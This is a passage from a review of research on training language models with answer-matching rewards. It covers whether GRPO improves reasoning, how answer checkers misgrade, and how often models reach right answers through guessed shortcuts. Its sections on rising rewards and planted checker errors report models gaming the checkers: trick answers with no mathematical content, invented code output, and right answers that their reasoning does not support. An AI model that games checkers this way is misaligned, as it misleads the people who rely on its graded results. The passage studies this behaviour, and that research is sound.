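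Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the base model was mostly guessing, and read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed the problems that the base model could occasionally guess without any working. Of the six hard problems left, the base model had a sound solution to five and the trained model to four. These samples are tiny, but they count against the objection.

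### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution as correct only if both its answer and its chain of thought (CoT) are correct. The formula is the same, except that c counts only these solutions. If a model writes 16 solutions, 4 of which have the right answer and only 1 of those has sound reasoning, Pass@4 is 73% but CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

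They applied both measures to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers. On Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one as K grew, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized them.

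The advantage was much weaker on two easier sets of problems, MATH-500 and AMC23, which the base model could already solve with sound reasoning if given enough attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues also tested a mathematics model that had learned from a stronger model's solutions before its reinforcement learning. Training on answers brought that model no clear gain at large K, even on the stricter measure.

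The result depends on how well an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution three times and reported results under three rules, which required at least one, most or all of the checks to pass. If the judge wrongly approved a random 20% of flawed solutions in each check, only 0.8% would pass all three. But repetition removes only errors that vary from one check to the next. If the judge misses a mistake because the solution is written confidently, it can miss the same mistake in all three checks.

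Wen and colleagues read many of the solutions themselves, focusing on problems where a model had a few right answers but the judge rejected all the reasoning. This tests whether the judge was too harsh, but is less useful for testing whether it was too lenient toward the trained model, whose solutions it mostly approved. They acknowledge that their result could also mean the model learned to write reasoning in which this particular judge finds no errors.

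A second experiment relies less on the judge. Wen and colleagues trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of reinforcement learning. Copies that imitated later solutions scored higher on AIME, and those that imitated the final model nearly matched its single-attempt accuracy. Later solutions were better training data even when the judge had found mistakes in them. They evidently contain something useful, though it may be a habit such as checking intermediate results rather than an absence of errors.

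### Why rewarding answers can favor sound reasoning

The proof's main premise, which Wen and colleagues call the "Logic Prior", is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Let p be the share of a model's solutions that are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability α (alpha), and unsound ones with probability β (beta), where α is greater than β. The proof also assumes a large group of solutions whose rewards are not all equal.

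Under answer matching, a sound solution earns α on average and an unsound one earns β. The group's mean reward, μ (mu), is therefore

μ = pα + (1 − p)β

With σ (sigma) for the standard deviation of the rewards, GRPO's advantage formula then gives

expected advantage of a sound solution = (α − μ) ÷ σ = (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

expected advantage of an unsound solution = (β − μ) ÷ σ = −p(α − β) ÷ σ

Since α − β and σ are both positive, the first expression is positive and the second is negative. On average, GRPO therefore makes sound solutions more likely and unsound ones less likely, even though the grader checks only the final answer.

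Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are sound, and the grader rewards sound solutions with probability α = 0.9 and unsound ones with probability β = 0.2. The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Rewards are either 0 or 1, so the standard deviation σ is √(0.41 × 0.59), or about 0.49. The expected advantage is about +1.00 for a sound solution and −0.43 for an unsound one.

These are averages over many solutions. In the same example, 34% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each gets the same advantage, +1.20, as a right answer from sound reasoning. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out rewarding the errors that cancel in the 3(x − 2) = x + 6 example. In that group of four solutions, half of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones had the right answer, so α equals β and answer matching gave neither kind an advantage on average.

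### Shortcuts that succeed often enough

The proof works for any property that makes a right answer more likely, because it doesn't depend on the meaning of "sound". In an earlier version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why solutions grow longer during training. More generally, any kind of solution becomes more common if its success rate is above the group's mean.

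"Unsound reasoning" includes both hopeless attempts and shortcuts that often work, so a shortcut can become more common without showing up in the theorem's average. The numbers in this second example are also invented.

| Kind of solution | Share | Right answers | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +1.31 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 60% | +0.65 |
| Failing | 60% | 0% | −0.65 |

The premise holds, because the two unsound kinds of reasoning together reach the right answer only 15% of the time, and their average advantage is −0.33. But training still reinforces one of them, the shortcut, because it is right more often than the group's mean of 30%.

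How training proceeds from here depends on how reliable the shortcut is. Suppose the share of each kind of solution grows or shrinks in proportion to its advantage. The shortcut's share then rises from 20% to about 27%, when the mean reward reaches 60% and the shortcut starts to lose ground to sound reasoning. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, sound reasoning first climbs from 20% to about 43% and then declines as the shortcut replaces it. By then few failing solutions remain to pull β down, so β has risen above α and the theorem's premise no longer holds. Training can therefore undo the premise on which the theorem's guarantee of steady progress depends.

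Wen and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO can reinforce false beliefs that happen to produce right answers. They repeated the training of DAPO-Qwen-32B and looked at questions that the model answered correctly almost every time after 400 steps. For the median question, the judge found sound reasoning in only about 70% of the right answers. Answer matching can't improve the reasoning in the other 30%, because when every answer in a group is right, the advantages are all zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Some of the 30% may be the judge's mistakes, but other researchers have found trained models using shortcuts on tasks where invalid reasoning is easier to identify.

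Another difficulty is that on hard problems, most rewarded solutions can be unsound. Suppose, again for illustration, that only 2% of solutions are sound, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05. The theorem still holds, with expected advantages of +3.33 for sound solutions and −0.07 for unsound ones. But sound solutions with right answers make up 1.8% of all solutions, and unsound solutions with right answers make up 4.9%, so about 73% of the rewarded solutions are unsound.

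The assumption of a large group matters here. In a group of sixteen solutions, there is a 67% chance of at least one right answer but only a 25% chance of a right answer with sound reasoning. So in roughly three out of five groups the model learns from, every rewarded solution is unsound. The average over many groups still favors sound reasoning, but a short training run on a few such problems could easily reinforce the unsound solutions.

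### Right answers that the reasoning doesn't support

Answer accuracy can rise without any lasting gain in reasoning. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about images. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and had a judge check whether the reasoning supported the final answer. In one example, the model's working arrived at −11, but its boxed answer was 10, which was correct.

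The table shows results before training, after answer matching alone, and after answer matching combined with three other rewards. For the first added reward, a reward model scores each step. For the second, a language model scores each solution's reasoning, and for the third, it ranks the solutions that have the right answer.

| Reward | Right answers | Right and supported | Right but unsupported |
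|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 47.3% | 1.7% |
| Answer matching | 53.6% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| With step scores | 49.1% | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| With a score for each solution | 53.8% | 52.3% | 1.5% |
| With a ranking of right solutions | 55.9% | 54.7% | 1.2% |

Training with answer matching raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from correct answers that the model's own reasoning didn't support. Ranking correct answers by their reasoning improved both accuracy and how well the reasoning supported the answers. Every run used the same training questions and algorithm, so the differences among the trained models come from the reward.

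With answer matching alone, the share of supported right answers reached 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps, then fell late in training, to 47.4% by step 140. A reliable shortcut would produce this pattern, as in the illustration where sound reasoning first becomes more common and then less so. Wen and colleagues also saw sound reasoning improve most early in training, but in their run it kept improving slowly.

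Jia and colleagues measured whether a solution supports its final answer, which is a narrower test than whether the solution is sound. A solution in which two mistakes cancel can pass. Their judge also made errors. It had no access to the images, so it sometimes flagged a solution that correctly described a picture option and then gave only that option's letter. It also flagged some solutions in which the model had only revised an earlier conclusion. Both problems affect the results before and after training, but longer solutions with more revisions could inflate the measured increase.

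### Reasoning that the model doesn't need

A model may also write reasoning that plays no part in its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. For the first measure, they cut the reasoning off at every point, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its eventual answer changed. A score near zero means the model had settled on the answer before it began to reason.

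For the second measure, they deleted the final answer from the reasoning and asked another language model to answer from what remained, once with the original question and once without it. If the two answers agreed, the reasoning counted as clear enough to stand by itself. This test is lenient, since reasoning can pass without including every necessary step.

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on answers alone raised its accuracy, but its reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks and less self-sufficient on 17. Importance and self-sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well or better.

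The theorem accounts for this result too. If a model can find the answer without using its written reasoning, sound and unsound reasoning lead to right answers about equally often. The gap between α and β is then close to zero, so training does little to favor sound reasoning.

### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information about the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 after training with correct rewards and 21.4 points after training with random ones. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

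*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The same rewards had little effect on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or made it worse.

The theorem can't explain such gains. A random reward goes to sound and unsound solutions equally often, which makes α equal to β, so neither kind has an expected advantage. Researchers have proposed several other causes:

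- The test may understate what the model could do before training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that putting questions into the model's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's accuracy, so part of the later gain may be a recovery from an unsuitable format.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on meaningless rewards leads Qwen models to retrieve memorized answers.
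- GRPO's limit on the size of each update may have a side effect. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), random rewards combined with this limit mainly change how widely the model spreads its choices among possible next words.
- Random updates may make existing abilities easier to use. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of a model changed by different amounts after training on identical solutions with identical random rewards.

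Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. These explanations can also be true together, because a model with memorized answers or unused skills can improve more from any change that brings them out.

Comparing a model before and after training isn't enough to show that answer matching improves reasoning. Some of the change might also have occurred with random rewards, and measuring how much requires training a model that way. Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, which belongs to the Qwen2.5 family, but not with a version trained on random rewards. Their results on AIME 2025 can't be due to memorization, but they could be due to the model making better use of abilities it already had.

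*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports that last possibility. It examines the activity patterns inside models that represent errors in arithmetic reasoning, and concludes that training on answers changes the distribution of outputs without reshaping those patterns. Yue and colleagues hold a similar view, but a model that chooses its sound solutions more often is still a better reasoner for anyone who reads only one solution.

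### Where guessing explains the disagreement

Many of these results are consistent once the tasks are sorted by how easily a model can reach the right answer without sound reasoning. In Jia and colleagues' data, answer matching raised accuracy on 1,990 multiple-choice questions from 51.8% to 55.8%, but the share of supported right answers slipped from 49.4% to 48.8%. On the 510 open-ended questions, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 44.7%, and the share of supported right answers also rose, from 38.6% to 41.6%.

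The training questions also matter. When Jia and colleagues trained the same model on GSM8K, whose numerical answers are hard to guess, supported right answers on the image benchmarks rose from 47.2% to 50.7%, and unsupported right answers fell from 1.9% to 1.2%. The researchers caution that the two training sets differ in more than the presence of images. The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the image-trained model finished with 49.9% supported right answers in this second comparison, up from 47.4% in the first.

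Results on school arithmetic conflict, and guessing doesn't explain why. Palandye and colleagues saw the share of valid reasoning fall after training. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K answers in much the same way. On problems the model could solve both before and after training, GPT-4o rated more of the solutions free of errors afterwards, up to 96%.

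Samineni and colleagues looked only at solutions with right answers, which may account for part of the difference. Their measure is also unreliable. In their test on human-labeled solutions, GPT-4o identified the type of error, or the lack of one, only 57.8% of the time.

The two groups also disagree about programming, where a solution must pass a set of tests and lucky guesses are rare. Wen and colleagues tested two models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions before going through reinforcement learning. Both still did better than their starting models on recent competition problems, even with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up on programming, as they had in mathematics. One of their trained models had also first learned from a stronger model, so that difference doesn't by itself explain the disagreement.

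Problem difficulty may be part of the answer. Wen and colleagues found that when K was large, one of their two models still differed from its starting point only on medium and hard problems. They also credit the quality of the training, but the models they compared differ in data, training length and algorithm all at once.

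## How answer checkers fail during training

Answer matching can reinforce unsound reasoning even when the checker grades every answer correctly. Real checkers also reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, and these two errors affect training very differently.

### How a rule compares two answers

A rule-based checker is a program with no language model in it. It extracts the final answer and removes differences in spacing and formatting. The simplest checkers then check whether the remaining text is identical to the reference answer. More complex ones convert both answers into mathematical expressions and test whether those are equal, so they can match 1/2 with 0.5.

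*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as an example of equal answers that a rule may fail to match. The programmer has to add a rule that an hour contains 60 minutes, and similar rules for other units. Ignoring the units would leave 3 and 180 unequal, and would make the checker accept "3 minutes" for "3 hours". In another example, the reference answer is π/4 and the model's answer is 45°. Because π/4 can also be a plain number, about 0.785, the checker needs the information that the question asks for an angle as well as a conversion rule.

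Longer answers can be written correctly in more ways. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that rule-based checking failed to match −4ni with −4in, because the letters came in a different order and the two answers used different typesetting codes for i.

### Why DeepSeek-AI chose rules

Despite these limits, DeepSeek-AI used rules to reward reasoning in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had observed models exploiting learned reward models during large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the process. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) had similarly described rules as resistant to manipulation. For that earlier model, DeepSeek-AI used a learned checker only where the reference answer was free-form text.

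Relying on rules limited what DeepSeek-AI could teach. Its 26,000 mathematics questions all had a number, an expression or an equation as the answer. The company left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. Its 22,000 science questions were all multiple choice. No rule can check whether a reply is helpful, so the company used reward models for general requests, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

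### Right answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured how often rule-based checkers misgrade answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets and collected 8,000 responses from language models. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

The researchers then ran three popular checkers on the responses of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics sets. Recall, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, was lower.

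| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mainly compares text) | 86% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 92% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 93% | 88% | 47% |

The often-quoted average of 86% therefore comes from the simplest checker, and better rules halve false rejections in mathematics. But the Hugging Face checker accepted a smaller share of right answers from reasoning models than from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only stronger models can solve.

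Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that 38.5% of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected were right. This is compatible with the previous, much lower figure because it is a share of rejected answers, not of right ones. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right and a checker rejects 14% of those, it rejects 112 right answers along with the 200 wrong ones, so 36% of the rejected answers are right. In *TinyV*, the most common cause of wrongful rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by formatting and notation.

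During training, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all solutions. Early on, it found no right answers for 50% of the problems, while a more careful check by language models found none for 35%. The model being trained therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

Huang and colleagues recovered some of the wrongly rejected answers with a hybrid checker, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rule rejects. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on DeepScaleR, one of the four mathematics sets. The model reached an average score of 57.3 on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with the rule alone. The second check added about a quarter to the training time.

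Each score comes from the best point in a run, so luck could explain part of such a small gap. But hybrids with a different language model also beat the rule, by 1.9 points after training on a second mathematics set and by 3.6 points in science.

### Rising rewards without better answers

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve the second check by fine-tuning its language model on about 20,000 verification examples. On answers the rule had rejected, the model's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

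The improved checker did worse when used as a reward. After about 450 training steps, the rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent grades for the model's solutions stayed well below them and later fell steeply. Training had reinforced answers that passed the checker despite having no mathematical content. A hybrid checker accepts an answer if either part accepts it, so the rule-based part couldn't block these answers.

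The best benchmark average in this run was 55.6, barely above the result for the rule alone. On the second mathematics set, the same checker led to a score of 55.5, against 58.7 for the rule. In science, the model finished at 35.9, slightly below its score before training.

The researchers also tested many checkers directly by giving them trick answers to 471 problems. The table compares four that they used as second checks in training. Its trick-answer column averages the results for six kinds of trick answer.

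| Second check | Recall on answers the rule rejected | Trick answers accepted | Exploited in training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 1.5 billion parameters | 49% | 18% | No |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 62% | 22% | Yes |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion | 86% | 14% | No |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 78% | 0.4% | No |

Accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict which checker the model would exploit, probably because a fixed test contains almost no meaningless answers, whereas training can make them common. The fine-tuned checker accepted about 30% of the simplest trick answers. On a problem the model solves one time in ten, such an answer would earn about three times the average reward.

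The number of trick answers a checker accepted didn't fully predict whether it would be exploited either. The general model accepted nearly as many as its fine-tuned version, yet the model in training didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a stronger model might exploit the same checker.

xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly. The other three are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that trick answers can steer this written reasoning toward the wrong verdict. They also think that training a checker only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore superficial features of the text.

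Size doesn't explain the difference, because an xVerify model with only half a billion parameters accepted at most 0.4% of any of the six kinds of trick. Large generative models can resist them too. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted at most 1.3%, although a mathematics model of the same size accepted up to 38%. The evidence from training is more limited because it comes from one run with xVerify, in which the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades throughout.

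### Answers that are harder to compare

The general-verifier model worked well in Huang's experiments but failed when the answers were more complicated. Aggarwal and colleagues created the Principia Collection, a set of about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these problems with each of three checkers, then repeated the comparison on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers. The table gives average scores across several benchmarks.

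| Checker used in training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Hugging Face rules | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a large general model | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of checker made little difference when answers were simple but determined the result when they were complex. Training with general-verifier lowered the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 12.5% to 0.4%. The checker probably accepted wrong answers and the model learned from them, since rejecting correct answers would more likely have slowed learning than reversed it. GPT-OSS-120B may have had an advantage as a checker because it also produced the reference answers, but the benefit of using it extended to AIME problems, which came from elsewhere and have numerical answers.

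Aggarwal and colleagues also asked people to judge 168 pairs of answers, all chosen because the Hugging Face checker and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed on them. The checker judged only 6% of the pairs correctly, while general-verifier judged 83% correctly. Because of how the pairs were chosen, the 6% isn't the checker's normal accuracy.

The sample shows that rules can wrongly accept complex answers as well as wrongly reject them. The published figures imply that the rule accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that only 5 of those 93 were right. The 99% precision that Huang and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for answers like these.

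### When errors only slow training

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) calculate how random checker errors affect GRPO. If a checker accepts right answers with probability T and wrong ones with probability F, the expected advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong one is (T − F) ÷ σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. This is the formula from Wen and colleagues' theorem, applied to right and wrong answers.

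When half of a model's answers are right, a perfect checker separates the average scores of right and wrong answers by 2 standard deviations. A checker that accepts 86% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones reduces that gap to 0.85 ÷ 0.496, or about 1.71. As long as the checker accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, its errors slow training but don't change where it ends. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues confirmed this reversal in programming experiments with artificial random errors.

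The calculation assumes that every right answer has the same chance of rejection. Hou's random reversals met this condition, which helps explain why they did so little harm. A rule that can't convert units doesn't meet it, because it rejects a correct answer of "180 minutes" every time.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in an otherwise perfect checker. They trained a Qwen model and an OLMo model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

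| Planted error | What the model learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in one common format | To avoid the format | Slower improvement |
| Rejects right answers in English | Chinese (Qwen), or text that misled the language detector (OLMo) | Much slower improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Approximate answers | Stopped improving early |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite word | To add the word to mostly sound working | Stopped improving early |
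| Accepts anything with a certain programming term | To imitate code and invent its output | Fell to almost zero |

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer errors at first, but the model ended up worse. They suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

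Errors that arise naturally may do less damage than planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that sometimes pass incorrect programs. In three model families, training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, so a model can learn bad habits on some tasks even when the average shows no harm.

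### What each kind of error teaches

False rejection teaches a model to write answers in the form the checker expects. Suppose a model writes "3 hours" in two solutions, "180 minutes" in a third and a wrong answer in a fourth. If the checker accepts only "3 hours", the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the "180 minutes" solution gets the same penalty as the wrong one. Since sound reasoning also earns rewards in other solutions, the model should mainly learn to avoid the unusual form. This happened when Egashira's checker rejected a common format.

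Training may also discourage methods that tend to produce answers in unusual forms, such as a geometric argument that gives an angle in degrees when the answer key uses radians. This is an inference, and Egashira's addition problems could hardly test it because there are few ways to solve them. Xu and colleagues did find that models trained on easily checked answers performed poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check. If a checker rejects every right answer to some type of problem, the model can't learn from those problems.

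When a checker accepts wrong answers, the model learns to produce whatever passes most easily. In Egashira's experiment with near misses, almost every answer passed by about step 50, so training put little pressure on the model to become more exact. Meaningless answers probably spread first on hard problems, where real attempts seldom succeed, though Huang and colleagues didn't report their results by difficulty. Judges that grade with rubrics can also reward text that only looks right.

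A wrong answer key makes the checker reject every right answer to a problem and accept a particular wrong one, so T is zero and F can't be lower than T. Some earlier studies still reported that models learn almost as well from wrong keys as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such study were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent form.

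After removing these, Zhu and Kang trained a mathematics model using only wrong answer keys. It scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The wrong keys were answers from the same base model, so training rewarded mistakes it already tended to make.

The effect of wrong answer keys also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a Llama model scored worse on mathematics benchmarks once half or more of its training problems had wrong keys. Its training reward hardly changed, which suggests that it was memorizing the keys. Wrong keys did less harm to models whose reasoning supported their answers before training.

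Occasionally using a better checker can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. When the errors had only stopped the model from improving, a perfect check every tenth step restored most of the lost progress. With the programming term, training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse took a perfect check every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning.

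## Right answers without valid derivations, and training against them

A better answer checker still can't detect whether a model guessed. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined how often recent models take shortcuts on hard science problems, which they call "solution hacking". In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues trained a model to stop reaching right answers through bad reasoning.

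### Shortcuts in place of the tested step

Ren and colleagues count a right answer as a shortcut if, at an essential step, the solution bypasses the skill that the problem tests. They ask whether the problem was written to test that step, whether the model avoided the skill or just used it in an unexpected way, and whether the reasoning establishes the answer, which takes more than showing that the answer fits some of the problem's conditions.

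Trying candidate answers is legitimate if the model first works out what the data require and then rules out the rivals, but it can also be a shortcut. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, checked that the percentage matched, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

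The audit sorts shortcuts into five strategies and a leftover category, which includes dropping a condition and solving the easier problem that remains. The percentages below are shares of all shortcuts in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a number by repeated calculation | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates until one fits | 7% | 1% | 4% |
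| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44% | 66% | 19% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer, often from memory, and checks that it fits | 25% | 12% | 60% |

These shares are rough. When an early version of the audit's automatic judge and a human expert both found a shortcut, they put it in the same category only 48% of the time.

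In the main example from mathematics, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched the number. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because a local search replaced the intended number theory.

That verdict is disputable. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so once the search finds six primes that multiply to the given number, no other answer is possible. The search may bypass the intended method, but finding those primes still proves the answer. Some of the audit's shortcuts are therefore sound solutions by an unwelcome method, and the shortcut category only partly overlaps with correct answers reached by unsound reasoning.

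Looking for wrong steps doesn't reliably identify shortcuts either, partly because a numerical search can be carried out without error. Ren and colleagues gave a step checker 226 solutions with right answers, 109 of which were shortcuts. It flagged 53% of the honest solutions, usually for small slips, and passed 15% of the shortcuts.

### How often models take shortcuts

Shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems and easy competition problems, 28.3% on olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists. The formal definition of a shortcut requires a right answer, but these rates include solutions with wrong answers because the judge isn't told which answers are right.

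An answer-matching reward credits only right answers, so the share of right answers that relied on shortcuts matters more here. It ranged from 8.2% to 44.1% across eleven models on the two harder groups of problems. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Right answers | Shortcuts among right answers | Right without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
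| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had more that passed the audit.

Difficulty isn't the only influence on shortcut rates. PHYBench, a set of hard physics problems, had one of the lowest, at 16%, compared with 42% for the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suspect that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula, though they present this only as a pattern in the data.

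Weaker models took more shortcuts, but their shortcuts led to right answers less often. GPT-4.1's did so only 7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published rates imply that about 43% of shortcut solutions were right, compared with 42% of its other solutions. If shortcuts were right as often as other solutions to the same problem, the premise of Wen and colleagues' theorem would fail, and answer matching would not favor derivations over shortcuts. But the audit can't show whether this happens, because it pools problems of different difficulty.

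### How far to trust the audit

The automatic judge is a majority vote of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. To calibrate it, 21 experts with doctorates labeled 300 solutions. Only one expert labeled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would have agreed.

On the 120 solutions held back for testing, the judge agreed with the experts 75% of the time. Over the whole set, a judge that never flagged a shortcut would have agreed about 65% of the time. The actual judge caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts that experts had found (61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 honest solutions (17%).

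Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the judge's missed shortcuts outnumbered its false flags. The rates may not be lower bounds where shortcuts are rarer. Given 100 solutions with 10 shortcuts, a judge with these error rates would catch about 6 and wrongly flag about 15 other solutions, for a total of 21. Adjusting an earlier judge's results to match the full collection of solutions raised the estimates, but the audit gives no separate error rates for right answers.

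Another weakness in the comparison between models is that they aren't all judged by the same rule. No model judges its own solutions, so each of the three judging models is judged only by the other two, and both must agree before a solution counts as a shortcut. For the other eight models, two votes out of three are enough. Gemini's 8.2%, the lowest figure in the audit, comes from the two-judge rule, which makes a solution less likely to be counted as a shortcut.

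The experts also found wrong reference answers or impossible conditions in about 3% of the sampled problems, and two of these had led the judge to flag honest work. The rate may be higher in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions have wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, later put the error rate at 18%. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), also from Alibaba, have released a corrected version.

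### Asking for a derivation or nothing

Ren and colleagues also tried to prevent shortcuts by changing the instructions. In the strictest version, the model had to name its method, derive the answer and mark each key step as derived or guessed. If it guessed any key step, it had to write that it could not solve the problem rigorously.

On a hard set of math problems, this reduced accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the models abstained 27.3% of the time. The share of solutions that were correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had depended on shortcuts.

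By these figures, though, 6 of the 13 lost percentage points came from solutions that the judge had accepted as honest. The audit's detailed results for mathematics support the conclusion better, because accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%, while accuracy without shortcuts fell only from 41.8% to 40.6%. The two sets of figures give different estimates of how much honest work the strict instruction suppresses.

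A milder instruction, which allowed a search when that was the intended method and the model covered every case, worked better. Accuracy in mathematics then fell only to 51.5%, while accuracy without shortcuts rose to 44.6%. In physics, where few right answers had come from shortcuts, the strict instruction mostly did harm, lowering accuracy without shortcuts from 26.7% to 20.9%.

### Whether answer rewards teach shortcuts

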